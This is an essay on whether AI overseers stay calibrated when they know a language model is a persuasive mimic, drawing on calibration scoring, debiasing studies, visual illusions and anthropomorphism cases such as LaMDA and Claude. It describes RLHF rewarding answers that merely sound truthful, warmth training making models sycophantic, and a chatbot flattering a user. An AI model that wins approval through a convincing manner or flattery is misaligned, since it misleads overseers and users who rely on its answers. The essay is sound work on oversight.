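# Whether overseers of AI can stay calibrated when they know a system is a persuasive mimic

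## Calibration, persuasive mimics, and what knowing could change

An *overseer* of artificial intelligence is a person or AI model that checks what AI systems produce and how they behave. Some overseers are *red-teamers*, who probe a model to find harmful or dishonest behaviour. *Raters* score or compare a model's answers, and developers often turn the scores into training data. *Monitors* watch a model at work and flag or stop what looks wrong.

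Overseers all have to decide how far to trust text that a language model wrote, often without the time or expertise to check it directly. A rater may have two minutes for a medical answer that would take a doctor an hour to verify. People in that position rely on how the answer comes across, and most of them know that this is risky. Developers tell users not to accept outputs uncritically, and anyone who tests models for a living has seen confident mistakes. Whether that knowledge keeps an overseer's trust in line with a model's reliability is an empirical question. It combines several questions, which we can separate using terms from psychology and statistics.

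### Why a language model is a persuasive mimic

A language model first learns to predict text that people wrote. In that text, a careful explanation with the right technical terms usually came from somebody who knew the subject, and a kind message usually came from somebody who meant at least some of it. The model learns to write in these ways on any topic. A *persuasive mimic* is a system that reproduces the outward signs of knowledge, sincerity or feeling, whether or not it has them. The term leaves open whether the system has a mind, and a mimic may well have the right answer, but its manner is poor evidence on either question.

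A later stage of training can widen the gap between manner and substance. Developers commonly refine their models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters score or rank a model's answers, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. The reward model then scores the language model's new answers in the raters' place, and training makes high-scoring answers more common. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), a study of how non-experts can judge better-informed advisers, points out that if raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, this procedure trains a model to sound truthful whether or not it is.

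When raters can check answers, they approve the correct ones, and RLHF rewards being right. On questions they find hard, they may approve wrong answers, and RLHF then rewards the errors. The errors that survive training will therefore tend to be ones that earlier raters missed, and a new overseer with similar abilities may miss them too.

Experiments suggest that a model can easily seem warm or competent without being reliable. In *Artificial Impressions* (2025), researchers prompted models to write messages displaying particular traits of warmth or competence, then asked people how warm and competent the messages seemed. The average ratings matched the prompted traits nearly as well as the raters matched each other. A few words in a prompt had changed how competent the writer seemed without adding to the model's knowledge. Warmth may even be a sign of lower reliability. *Training language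 models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that warm models also became more sycophantic, meaning more likely to go along with a user's mistaken belief. Human advisers, by contrast, are not usually less well informed because they are friendly.

### Calibration and how to score it

*Calibration* is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. When a perfectly calibrated judge reports 80% confidence, she is right 80% of the time. More loosely, the word also covers the match between people's trust in a system and its reliability, so too much suspicion is a failure too. An overseer who keeps rejecting the work of a model that is right 98 times in 100 is badly calibrated, even if she never lets an error through.

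The usual summary figure is the *expected calibration error*. To compute it, sort the judgments into groups by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size. Suppose a judge gives verdicts on 100 cases. On 50 of them she says she is 90% sure, and she is right on 35, or 70%. On the other 50 she says 60% and is right on 30, which is exactly 60%. Then:

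expected calibration error = 0.5 × |0.90 − 0.70| + 0.5 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.10

For scale, Michael and colleagues found calibration errors of between 0.11 and 0.17 in four experimental set-ups when they grouped their judges' final verdicts into bands of 10 percentage points.

Learning that she is overconfident would not help this judge much unless she also learned that the problem is in her 90% judgments. If she responds by taking 10 points off every judgment, she says 80% where she is right 70% of the time and 50% where she is right 60% of the time. Her error is still 0.10, as it would be after any uniform cut of up to 20 points, because the cut adds as much error to the second group as it removes from the first.

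Judges also need a reason to report their confidence honestly. A scoring rule awards points based on the probability a judge gave to the correct answer, and it is *proper* if honest reporting earns the best average score. The most obvious rule, which uses that probability as the score, is not proper. Under it, a judge who is 70% sure can expect 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 from reporting honestly, but 0.70 from claiming certainty.

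Michael and colleagues scored judges by the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round of argument they asked for. Ignoring that deduction, a judge who reports *p* when her real chance of being right is *q* has an expected score of *q* log *p* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* equals *q*. If her real chance is 70%, she averages −0.88 by reporting 70% and −1.10 by reporting 90%. The second score is worse than the −1 she would get by always reporting 50%. The rule penalizes confident errors heavily, as a rule for overseers should.

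*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) defines miscalibration as a systematic mismatch between a model's confidence and reality, and traces a range of familiar failures to it. The overseer's calibration is separate from the model's, since she usually sees its words and not its internal probabilities. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured the gap between models' confidence in their answers and people's confidence in those answers. Their 301 participants read questions with a model's explanation of its answer and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. People overestimated accuracy when they read the models' default explanations, and longer explanations raised their confidence further even when the answers were no more accurate.

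The choice of questions could explain some of the overestimate. The researchers picked questions to cover the range of model confidence fairly evenly, which left the models right on only 50% to 63% of them. Participants who were used to better performance would have guessed too high for that reason alone. The effect of length does not have this problem, because the researchers varied the length themselves. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o) are long out of date, but participants took length as a sign of knowledge regardless of which model produced the text.

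### Discrimination and the acceptance threshold

A perfectly calibrated overseer can still be useless for catching mistakes. If a model is right 70% of the time, an overseer who gives every answer a 70% chance of being right has zero calibration error but has caught no mistakes. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) makes the same point about models' confidence in their own answers: knowing the average error rate is different from knowing which answers are wrong. *Discrimination* is the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones, whatever one's general level of trust.

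Discrimination differs from the *acceptance threshold*, which is how convincing an output must be before the overseer accepts it. In signal detection theory, the branch of statistics that deals with such decisions, each output has a place on a scale of how convincing the overseer finds it. Plotted on this scale, right and wrong answers form two overlapping humps, with right answers more convincing on average. Discrimination is the distance between the humps, and the threshold is the point above which the overseer accepts an output. She can move the threshold at will, but she needs better information or skill to improve her discrimination.

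Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 70 right and 30 wrong. One rater judges them without any warning, and another first reads a warning that the model sometimes makes things up.

| | Right answers accepted (of 70) | Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | Correct verdicts (of 100) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwarned rater | 65 | 20 | 75 | 1.03 |
| Warned rater | 55 | 12 | 73 | 1.04 |

A correct verdict here means accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one. The last column is the standard measure of discrimination, called d-prime:

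d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The unwarned rater accepts 93% of the right answers and 67% of the wrong ones, which puts the humps 1.47 − 0.43 = 1.04 apart. The warned rater accepts 79% and 40%, which gives 0.79 + 0.25 = 1.04. The distance has hardly changed, but the threshold has moved up by about two thirds of a standard deviation, so the warning made the rater more cautious but no more skilful. An experimenter who counted only false acceptances (wrong outputs that an overseer approves) would see a drop from 20 to 12 and might report that the warning had worked.

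It may have been worth giving all the same. The warned rater avoids eight false acceptances and throws away ten more right answers, which is a good trade if approving a wrong answer costs more than 1.25 times as much as rejecting a right one. MacCoun (1998), in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, gives the general rule for setting such a threshold. Accept a claim when its probability exceeds

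p* = cost of a false acceptance / (cost of a false acceptance + cost of a false rejection)

If both errors are equally bad, p* is 0.5. If a false acceptance is nine times as bad as a false rejection, p* is 0.9, and a monitor would be right to stop an action that she thinks is 80% likely to be harmless, but she should still report 80%. As MacCoun notes, a difference in how bad the errors are can justify a stricter verdict but not a different reading of the evidence. People are also poor judges of their own strictness. In research on mock juries, estimates of p* based on how averse jurors were to each kind of error predicted verdicts better than the standards the jurors said they used.

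When discrimination is modest, caution means losing many correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* collects figures for how well models' confidence signals separate their correct answers from their incorrect ones. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. On realistic factual questions, the figures cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. (A d′ of 1 corresponds to about 0.76, so the two invented raters fall inside this range.) In one of the paper's examples, a model that wants to cut its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers must discard more than half of its correct answers.

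The second rater's notice was a *general warning* that the system sometimes errs, without specifying where. A *case-specific cue* indicates how likely the output under review is to be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues tested something like this by rewording a model's explanations to sound unsure when its internal confidence was low and sure when it was high. People's estimates then came closer to the truth on average, and people also got better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Becoming equally suspicious of every answer could not have produced that second improvement. However, such a cue is only as reliable as the model's internal confidence, and an overseer who suspects a model of dishonesty can hardly rely on how confident it claims to be.

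### Impression, belief and action

Knowing that a system is a persuasive mimic could correct an overseer's impression, belief or action. Her *impression* is how an output strikes her, for instance as expert or sincere. Her *belief* is the probability she would give, if asked, that the output is right. Her *action* is what she then does, such as approving the output, flagging it or paying for a second check.

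A person's impressions, beliefs and actions can differ. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. They still look unequal to a person who has measured them, even though she no longer believes they are. People can also act on advice they don't believe. Studies of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself, typically record what people did, but a busy operator can follow advice that she doubts.

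It therefore matters whether a study measured impressions, beliefs or actions. The people who rated messages for *Artificial Impressions* reported impressions. Steyvers and colleagues asked for probabilities, which are beliefs. The judges in the experiments of Michael and colleagues stated a probability in every round and also chose when to stop listening, which is an action with consequences. A warning that doesn't change the impression has failed only if the impression then influences the belief or the action. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025), a practical guide to decision-making, builds on this point by aiming for good decisions despite cognitive bias, without promising to remove the bias. Similarly, an overseer does her job if she sends an answer for an independent check even when she finds it completely convincing.

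### What it takes to correct an unwanted influence

In 1994 the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke described what a person needs in order to correct a biased belief or action. They used the term "mental contamination" for an unwanted judgment, feeling or act that arises from mental processing the person is not conscious of or cannot control. *Mental Contamination and the Debiasing Problem* (Wilson, Centerbar and Brekke, 2002) gives the example of a law firm partner who interviews a young African-American attorney, immediately dislikes him and argues against hiring him. Afterwards she wonders whether his race affected her. She can guess which way it would have biased her, but she cannot repeat the interview without that influence, so she cannot know how much of her dislike, if any, it explains.

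*A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (Wilson, Houston and colleagues, 1996) restates that people can correct for an influence only if they are aware it has occurred, are motivated to correct it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over their responses to adjust them.

A rater who has read that a model sometimes states falsehoods in a confident tone knows that this can influence her, but not whether it is affecting her verdict on the answer in front of her. She may well be motivated to correct for it. The bias seems clearly to be towards too much trust, unless she has heard so many warnings that she already trusts too little, but she hasn't learned how large it is. If she can't look up the facts, she can only mark every answer down a little, which amounts to raising her threshold.

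Warning people about a bias has erratic effects. Econlib's *Overcoming Bias* (2010), a blog post, quotes Wilson and Brekke's survey of experiments in which researchers drew people's attention to a biasing influence. Awareness removed the bias in some studies, but in others people corrected too little, too much, or not at all. Some of the overcorrection appeared in studies of priming, in which an experimenter brings an idea such as kindness to mind and people then judge a stranger to be kinder. When people realised that the idea had come to mind for an arbitrary reason, they often rated the stranger as less kind than they normally would.

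The 1996 experiments tested the conditions more directly by using anchoring, in which an arbitrary number pulls a later estimate toward it. In the largest experiment, 408 students estimated how many physicians the local phone book listed, a subject they said they knew little about. Most first copied a high "ID number" and compared it with the number of physicians. Some of these students also read a warning that a number in one's head can influence later answers, and a request not to let that happen. One version of the warning correctly said that large numbers raise estimates, and another wrongly said that they lower them. Some students read the warning only after making the comparison, or after giving an estimate.

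None of it removed the effect. Students who had seen no number guessed 219 physicians on average. Groups correctly told the direction in advance averaged between 487 and 539, and those told the wrong direction averaged 641. Students warned only after estimating had averaged 745, and they lowered their figure when offered the chance, but not by enough. So people used what they had learned about direction, but fell short because nobody could tell them how far to adjust.

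The students also thought that anchors mainly affected other people. The warnings persuaded them that anchors affect people in general, but did not change how much influence they reported on their own answers. Those who said the number had not affected them at all still gave an average estimate of 365. In a smaller experiment, the researchers offered dinner for two for the most accurate estimate. The anchor's effect was as strong as before, although students competing for the prize on that question believed they were less susceptible than others.

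Correcting for a model's fluent answer is, if anything, harder than correcting for an arbitrary ID number. The number carries no information and should be ignored, but a good model's answer is usually right, so the ideal correction is a partial discount of unknown size. The type of anchor may also matter. Someone else can supply an anchor, as a model does with its answer, or people can generate their own and adjust from it by deliberate effort. *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring*, a later paper, argues that several mechanisms produce the anchoring effect, and that warnings and incentives act differently on these two types.

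Instructions that change what people do with the evidence have a better record than appeals to be careful. MacCoun describes experiments in which people rated a study more highly when its results suited their own opinions. This bias persisted when they were told to be unbiased, but disappeared when they were told to consider how they would have rated the same study if its results had gone the other way. In the anchoring experiments, one group resisted the bias without any instruction. When Wilson and colleagues asked students how many countries belong to the United Nations, those who rated themselves knowledgeable on the question were not swayed by the arbitrary number, presumably because they could recall an answer of their own.

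## Visual illusions that persist after they are explained

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal, even after the viewer has measured them. The German psychiatrist and sociologist Franz Carl Müller-Lyer published it in 1889. One line ends in arrowheads, with the fins folded back over the line. The other ends in fins that flare outwards, and it looks longer. A viewer who has measured the lines will bet money that they are equal, and will cut two equal strips of wood if asked to copy them.

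A viewer who has checked the lines in a visual illusion could hardly have better knowledge of them. She knows about the lines in front of her, not just drawings of this type, and she can check them again whenever she likes. This knowledge completely corrects what she believes and how she acts.

Psychologists still disagree about what causes the illusion. The Illusions Index's *Müller-Lyer*, an entry in an online catalogue of illusions, covers three main explanations. The visual system may treat the fins as signs of depth, take the line with flared fins to be farther away, and enlarge it to compensate. It may count the fins as part of the line. Or the viewer may confuse the length of the line with the distance between the tips of the fins. The error doesn't come from a false belief about the drawing on any of these accounts, so it is not surprising that knowing the lines are equal doesn't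 correct it.

### Whether beliefs can change what people see

In 1983 the philosopher Jerry Fodor used the illusion to argue that the mind is at least partly modular. A module processes one kind of information without using everything else the person knows. On this view, the lines still look unequal because the ruler's measurement never reaches the part of the visual system that determines how long they look. In 1999 the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn defended a version of the thesis limited to "early vision", a restricted and possibly unconscious part of visual processing. Firestone and Scholl, in *Cognition does not affect perception* (2016), went further and argued that there is no good evidence that beliefs, desires or emotions directly change what people see.

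One persistent illusion can't establish such a general claim, since a belief might change other appearances even if it doesn't change this one. Firestone and Scholl counted more than 175 papers since 1995 that reported such changes. According to these papers, a heavy backpack makes hills look steeper, chocolate looks closer than faeces, and thinking about unethical acts makes the world look darker.

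Firestone and Scholl tested the claim that thinking about unethical acts makes a room look darker, using the same logic that exposes an old mistake about El Greco. People once thought he painted elongated figures because astigmatism stretched everything he saw. But it would have stretched his canvas too, and the two distortions would have cancelled out. In the original experiment on unethical acts, people rated the room's brightness on a numerical scale. Firestone and Scholl replaced the numbers with patches of grey. If the room really looked darker to these people, the patches should have looked darker too, and the effect should have disappeared. They still chose darker patches, so thinking about wrongdoing had changed their answers without changing how the room looked.

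The same test cast doubt on a report that doorway-like gaps look narrower to people holding a wide rod. The effect persisted when people used a second gap to give their estimates, although that gap should have looked narrower too and cancelled the effect. Firestone and Scholl traced the persistent effect to task demands, the cues that lead participants to answer as they think the experimenter expects.

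Several replies disputed the article's conclusion. Some commentators restated the evidence for particular effects or appealed to theories in which the brain constantly predicts its own input, and others thought the article had treated two separate issues as one. The lines in the Müller-Lyer figure still look unequal whoever is right about the general thesis.

Even the strict thesis allows experience to change what people see. Firestone and Scholl discuss experiments in which viewers tended to see a familiar shape, such as a woman's profile, as the object in a picture and the rest as background. Turning the shape upside down removed the tendency, even when viewers knew what the shape was. Past exposure had made their vision more sensitive to certain contours. If the thesis is right, years of looking at images might still change what people see, even though an explanation would not.

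### Illusions among people who read medical scans

Wincza, Hartley and colleagues, in *Specific visual expertise reduces susceptibility to visual illusions* (2025), tested whether people who interpret medical images are less susceptible to illusions. There was reason to doubt it, because expertise with scans usually doesn't transfer to other visual tasks. Radiologists, for example, are no faster than other people at finding Wally in a crowded picture. The researchers compared 44 experts, who had an average of 12 years' experience, with 107 students of psychology, medicine and radiography. The experts were qualified radiologists, trainee radiologists and radiographers who report on scans.

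Everyone judged three other illusions besides the Müller-Lyer figure. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a circle looks larger among small circles than among large ones. In the Ponzo illusion, two equal horizontal lines lie across a pair of lines that converge toward the top, and the upper horizontal line looks longer. The Shepard Tabletops are two identical parallelograms that seem to have different proportions because they are drawn as tables at different angles.

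On each trial of the experiment, participants had to choose the larger of two circles, lines or tables, which always differed in size. In 20 of the 24 trials for each illusion, the illusion made the wrong answer more tempting. The real difference ranged from 2% to 18% for the Ebbinghaus and Shepard figures and from 4% to 36% for the other two. Wincza and colleagues report proportions correct but no standardised effect sizes for the comparison of experts and students, so the last column below converts the proportions into odds ratios. An odds ratio of 2 means that the experts' odds of a correct answer were twice the students'.

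| Illusion (misleading trials) | Experts correct | Students correct | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebbinghaus | 49% | 29% | 2.4 |
| Ponzo | 61% | 52% | 1.4 |
| Müller-Lyer, differences of 28–36% | 96% | 87% | 3.6 |
| Müller-Lyer, differences of 4–20% | no significant gap | no significant gap | – |
| Shepard Tabletops | no significant gap | no significant gap | – |

The experts were less susceptible than the students, but the illusion still affected them. People can detect a 2% size difference without the surrounding circles, yet on the Ebbinghaus figure the experts did no better than chance. The students did considerably worse than chance.

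Participants knew in general that they were looking at illusions, but not which answer was right on any trial. The researchers told them not to try to "see through" the figures and to answer quickly from their first impression, so the scores measure impressions more than considered beliefs. A participant could still have got every misleading trial right without seeing any better, by always choosing whichever circle looked smaller, much as a rater who rejects everything catches every error. The remaining four trials for each illusion guarded against this, because the drawing favoured the right answer and the trick would fail. Wincza and colleagues excluded 46 people who got fewer than three of these four right on an illusion. They included 15 experts, about a quarter of those tested, and a similar share of the students.

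The proposed explanation is that experts learn to focus on a small area of an image and ignore what surrounds it. That would explain the Shepard result, since the error there comes from the angles of the tables and there are no misleading surroundings to ignore, though the task may just have been too hard for everyone. Radiologists also get unusually good feedback about size. They may suspect at a glance that a blood vessel is too wide, then immediately measure it with the software's calipers.

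A randomised experiment supports the claim about attention. Mundy (2014), in *Testing day*, assigned 306 people to attend to the details of a set of figures, to attend to their overall shape, or to a control condition. The task took five minutes. Afterwards, people who had attended to details experienced a weaker Müller-Lyer illusion than the control group, and those who had attended to overall shape experienced a stronger one. So how people look at figures can change the strength of the illusion, at least briefly. It is harder to establish whether a career in radiology permanently instils such a way of looking.

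People who choose radiology or stay in it may have had less susceptible vision from the start. If people with less susceptible vision were choosing the profession, beginners should already have an advantage. Wincza and colleagues tested this by comparing 12 radiography students with 12 psychology students and found no significant difference. But with only 12 people per group, only a very large advantage was likely to show up, and the comparison can't rule out that less suitable trainees leave later.

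There are other reasons for caution. The experts were 36 years old on average and the students 22.5. Age did not predict performance in the researchers' models, but age and group were so closely linked that their effects are hard to separate. Many of the experts took the test at a table in a conference corridor, while most other participants sat in a cubicle. Among the experts, neither years of experience nor the number of images viewed per day predicted resistance to the illusions. If practice is responsible for the resistance, more practice should help more, unless the benefit comes early and then levels off.

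### Illusions that weaken with practice

Older experiments studied practice more directly, by having people judge the same illusion hundreds of times. In 1902 the psychologist Charles Judd reported a study of two people, himself and an observer who knew no psychological theory. According to a review of this work in Dewar's 1965 thesis, *Stimulus Determinants of the Müller-Lyer Illusion and its Decrement*, the illusion disappeared for both after nearly 1,000 trials, although nobody told them how they were doing. Judd knew all about the illusion before the study, but he stopped seeing it only after practice.

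Neither man could tell how much the fins were influencing him. A review of Judd's paper, Max Meyer's *Literaturbericht* (1902), notes that both at first had the impression that they were ignoring the fins entirely, but their judgments showed that the fins still affected them. People in the anchoring experiments made a similar mistake when they said that an arbitrary number had not affected them.

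The two men's learning was also less secure than it looked. It carried over to figures with different angles and lengths, but the illusion returned at full strength when Judd swapped the left and right sides of the figure, as *The Effect of Practice on the Reduction of the Muller-Lyer Illusion* (Cerni, 1959) recounts. The illusion then faded faster than the first time. In another early study in Dewar's review, people made 40 judgments a day for 12 to 35 days. Feedback on their errors helped them improve, but when the researchers retested two of them two years later, the illusion was as strong as ever.

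Practice may rarely eliminate the illusion completely. Dewar (1967) gave people 500 trials in *Effect of length of oblique lines and prominence of the horizontal line*, and the illusion weakened but did not vanish. It came close to zero only when he made the horizontal line more prominent than the fins.

Repetition may not be what weakens the illusion. The psychologists Wolfgang Köhler and Julia Fishback proposed in 1950 that prolonged viewing changes the brain tissue that responds to the figure. Dewar's review favours a learning account, in which people gradually get better at attending to the line. In his final experiment, people tested on a figure with wide-angled fins did better if they had trained on one with sharply angled fins than if they had trained on the wide-angled figure itself. *Decrement of the Müller-Lyer and Poggendorff illusions* (2006) describes five further experiments.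 The illusions weakened if people kept scanning the figure between trials or waited no more than 20 seconds, but not after longer breaks. The exception was the Müller-Lyer illusion, which weakened even with 40-second breaks for people told to ignore the fins and attend to the line.

One result in the 1965 thesis suggests that explanations can help. The psychologist P. T. Mountjoy correctly told one group which way the illusion works, told a second group the opposite, and told a third group nothing. The correctly informed group reached almost zero error in fewer than 25 trials. The misinformed group did not improve, and the uninformed group fell in between. Urging people to do their best on every trial made no difference.

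These people may have learned to see the lines accurately, or they may have learned to correct deliberately, by setting the adjustable part a little away from where it looked right. Both would produce the same setting, so the measurements can't distinguish them. Another experiment in the thesis hints at deliberate correction. When the psychologist R. H. Day asked people to make the lines physically equal, their errors shrank over 50 trials, but the errors stayed the same when he asked them to make the lines look equal.

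Telling a person that two lines are equal corrects her belief about them but doesn't change how they look. Telling her which way the error runs, or where to look, can improve her later judgments if she has many chances to apply the advice to similar figures. Long practice with images may change how the figures look, which is how Wincza and colleagues interpret their results, but that is no reason to expect the same effect from an explanation and a few minutes of trying to correct for the illusion.

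### How well the analogy fits AI oversight

Writers on AI already use the word "illusion". The philosopher Jonathan Birch, for example, applies it to the sense that a chatbot is a lasting companion. The comparison with visual illusions is encouraging for overseers in one respect, since after the Müller-Lyer figure is explained, a viewer still sees lines of unequal length but believes they are equal and acts accordingly.

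But she manages this because she has a ruler and knows which way the error goes, which is the same every time. An overseer reading a model's confident legal analysis may have no quick way to check it, and she can't simply reject whatever looks convincing. Her position is closer to that of the participants in the radiologist study, who knew that the drawings were misleading but had nothing to measure them with. The students among them chose the right Ebbinghaus circle 29% of the time, but they had been told to go by first impressions, whereas an overseer can stop and think.

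Practice is also harder for overseers to get. A radiologist can measure a blood vessel seconds after guessing its width. A rater who approves a false answer may never find out, unless someone builds known failures into her training, as some instructors do for people who work with automated systems. The figure in Judd's experiment stayed the same for a thousand trials, while a developer may replace a model within months. If swapping the two sides of a drawing can bring an illusion back, skill at spotting one model's mistakes may not carry over to its successor.

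An overseer's trust, however, may be easier to change than the apparent length of a line. Fodor, Pylyshyn, and Firestone and Scholl defend a thesis about perception, while deciding whether a legal analysis is sound involves a good deal of reasoning. A manager impressed by a glowing reference may stop being impressed on learning that the referee sends the same letter for everyone. The wording is the same, but she now has reason to think the praise means little, and this may change how the praise strikes her as well as what she concludes from it.

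Judgments that are open to good reasons are also open to bad influences. In Firestone and Scholl's experiments, people's reports shifted because they had thought about wrongdoing or picked up on what the experimenter wanted, even though their vision had not changed. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, people gave a model's answers higher marks when the explanations were longer. They could have disregarded length if they had known it was uninformative, whereas people looking at an optical illusion cannot disregard the fins on a line.

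## Chatbots that seem to have minds to people who know how they work

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of geometric shapes moving around a screen and asked them to write down what happened. Only one viewer described it in purely geometric terms, according to Reinecke's *Humanizing Chatbots Is Hard To Resist*. The others wrote that the shapes fought, chased each other or wanted to escape. They all knew that a triangle has no wishes, but the impression came anyway, as with the Müller-Lyer illusion. This doesn't mean that anyone's beliefs were wrong, since Heider and Simmel asked for a description, and "the triangle is chasing the circle" is quicker to write than an account of each shape's path.

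*Anthropomorphism* means attributing human traits or mental states to something nonhuman. Conversation seems to prompt it at least as readily as movement does. *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* (Reinecke, Ting et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which one-year-olds watched an adult talk to a furry brown box that beeped in reply. When the box turned to one side, the infants looked that way too, as they do with people but not with ordinary objects.

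In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, one of the first chatbots, which picked out keywords from what a user typed and turned them into questions or stock replies. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. In his 1966 paper he warned that a program could easily create "the illusion of understanding, hence perhaps of judgment deserving credibility".

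The "perhaps" in that warning joins two different errors, being wrong about whether a program has a mind and being wrong about whether its answers are correct. An accountant who thinks of a chatbot as just a fancy calculator may still copy a wrong tax figure from it, while someone who thinks it has feelings may check everything it writes.

### Politeness towards computers

In the 1990s Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford University began testing whether people apply social rules to machines. Their theory, known as Computers Are Social Actors, holds that people do so automatically whenever a computer gives social cues. In a 2000 review, Nass and Youngme Moon called these responses "mindless" because people knew they were using a machine. *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions*, a later review, reports that people in these studies preferred computers that flattered them, liked a computer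 better if it praised other computers than if it praised itself, and cooperated more with a computer that belonged to their own colour-coded team.

The best-known experiment, from 1994, tested whether people are polite to computers. People give kinder answers when an interviewer asks about her own performance than when somebody else asks about it, and the experiment relied on this habit. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) describes the procedure. A computer taught each student 20 facts about American culture, supposedly chosen to suit what the student already knew. It set a 12-question test, told everyone that they had got the same eight questions right, and praised its own teaching. The students then rated the computer on 21 adjectives such as "helpful" and "friendly", half of them using the same computer and half using an identical one in the next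 room.

The researchers had avoided anything that might suggest a person, so the computer called itself "this computer", never "I". The students were also experienced users. Even so, those who answered on the same computer gave it an average score of 5.6, compared with 4.5 from those who answered next door. The ratings given on the same computer also varied less, which the researchers took as a sign that students were telling white lies.

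Heyselaar repeated the experiment with 132 people at a Dutch university, and both groups gave an average rating of 5.7. The same-computer group's ratings also no longer varied less than the other group's. With that many people, a difference of half a standard deviation would probably have shown up, and the original difference was about three times that size.

Heyselaar proposes that the effect depends on novelty. Students in the early 1990s used computers for email and word processing, and had rarely used one that commented on its own performance. Other social technologies seem to lose their appeal in a similar way. Children at first learn more from a robot tutor than from ordinary teaching, but the advantage fades after about three weeks. People who chatted with a bot for three weeks found it less likeable and believable over time. If Heyselaar is right, this contradicts the original theory,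 which held that experience should make no difference because human brains evolved when only living things behaved socially.

There are other possible explanations. The original comparison involved only 20 people, and very large effects from such small samples often shrink in replications. Heyselaar also suggests that people now expect computers to share data, so they may have been equally polite on both machines. Both Dutch groups rated the computer about as highly as the polite group had in 1994, which fits this suggestion, though a different population might just have liked the lesson more.

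An old desktop computer is also a poor stand-in for a system that holds a conversation. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) predicts that the theory will apply to chatbots because they are still new and give richer social cues. But *One size fits all?* (2026) reports that people treated robots less considerately than they treated other people. If familiarity does weaken social responses, raters who read model outputs all day should be less prone to them than newcomers. The cases of a Google engineer and a famous biologist suggest that familiarity may not weaken beliefs about a model's mind in the same way.

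### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

In 2022, Blake Lemoine was a software engineer at Google whose job included red-teaming LaMDA, a language model the company was developing, by chatting with it and looking for discriminatory speech. He knew that LaMDA was a language model, and he had far more access to it than any member of the public. Over many conversations he became convinced that it was sentient and that Google was denying it the rights of an employee. Google rejected the claim and later dismissed him. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, a 2026 review, notes that the scientific community also rejected the claim, and cites the case as evidence that technical expertise does not prevent people from mistaking fluent talk about the self for consciousness.

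Reinecke and colleagues point to how Lemoine phrased his questions. He told LaMDA he was assuming it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. A system that has learned to continue conversations plausibly will tend to answer yes to a question like that. An obvious check would be to suggest the opposite to the model and see whether it agreed with that too.

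Even if Lemoine misjudged whether LaMDA had a mind, he may have done the task Google gave him well and correctly identified every discriminatory sentence it wrote.

### Richard Dawkins and Claude

The evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins, known for attacking religious belief, described his conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude in *When Dawkins met Claude* (Dawkins, 2026), an essay published in the online magazine UnHerd in May 2026. He starts from the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. He takes it to imply that the longer and more searching the questioning a machine survives, the more confident we should be that it is conscious. Claude wrote him a sonnet on the Forth Bridge within seconds, then versions in the styles of Keats, Kipling and the famously bad poet William McGonagall. Dawkins asked what more it would take to convince a sceptic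 that such machines are conscious.

According to the Church Times, Dawkins knew that he was talking to a single instance of the program, which he named Claudia, and that "she" would end when he deleted the file of their conversation. But knowing this did not determine how the conversation felt to him. Hunter (2026), in *Is AI already conscious?*, quotes him as saying, "I totally forget that they are machines". He also kept his doubts about Claudia's consciousness from her for fear of hurting her feelings, so the impression that she was conscious affected his behavior even when he doubted it.

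Claude was more cautious. When Dawkins asked what it was like to be Claude, it replied that it did not know whether it had an inner life and that the conversation had felt engaging. It also praised one of his questions as possibly the most precisely formulated anyone had ever asked about its existence. Raters' preference for agreeable answers may help explain such compliments.

Much of the response to Dawkins' essay was ridicule, as Haggstrom notes in *On AI consciousness, the Turing test, solipsism and Richard Dawkins' new essay*, but some critics offered arguments. *Richard Dawkins Discovers AI and Philosophy* (2026) complains that Dawkins wrote outside his field and shows no sign of having properly consulted an expert. According to Mindplex's *Richard Dawkins reflects on AI consciousness*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accused him of confusing intelligence with consciousness, and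 argued that even a rich imitation of conscious speech proves very little about what is going on inside a machine.

Probability theory makes Marcus's second point more precise. After a conversation, the odds that a system is conscious should be:

odds after = odds before × P(conversation | conscious) / P(conversation | not conscious)

When a stranger describes her grief, the likelihood ratio is high, because something without feelings would be unlikely to produce that description. A language model has learned from millions of such descriptions and may produce one whether or not it feels anything. If so, the ratio is close to 1 and the odds barely change. Defector's *The Claude Delusion* objects that Dawkins spent less than two days on an investigation meant to be prolonged, but if each exchange has a ratio of 1, two years of them would not change the odds. By the same reasoning, a model's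 denial that it is conscious is poor evidence too.

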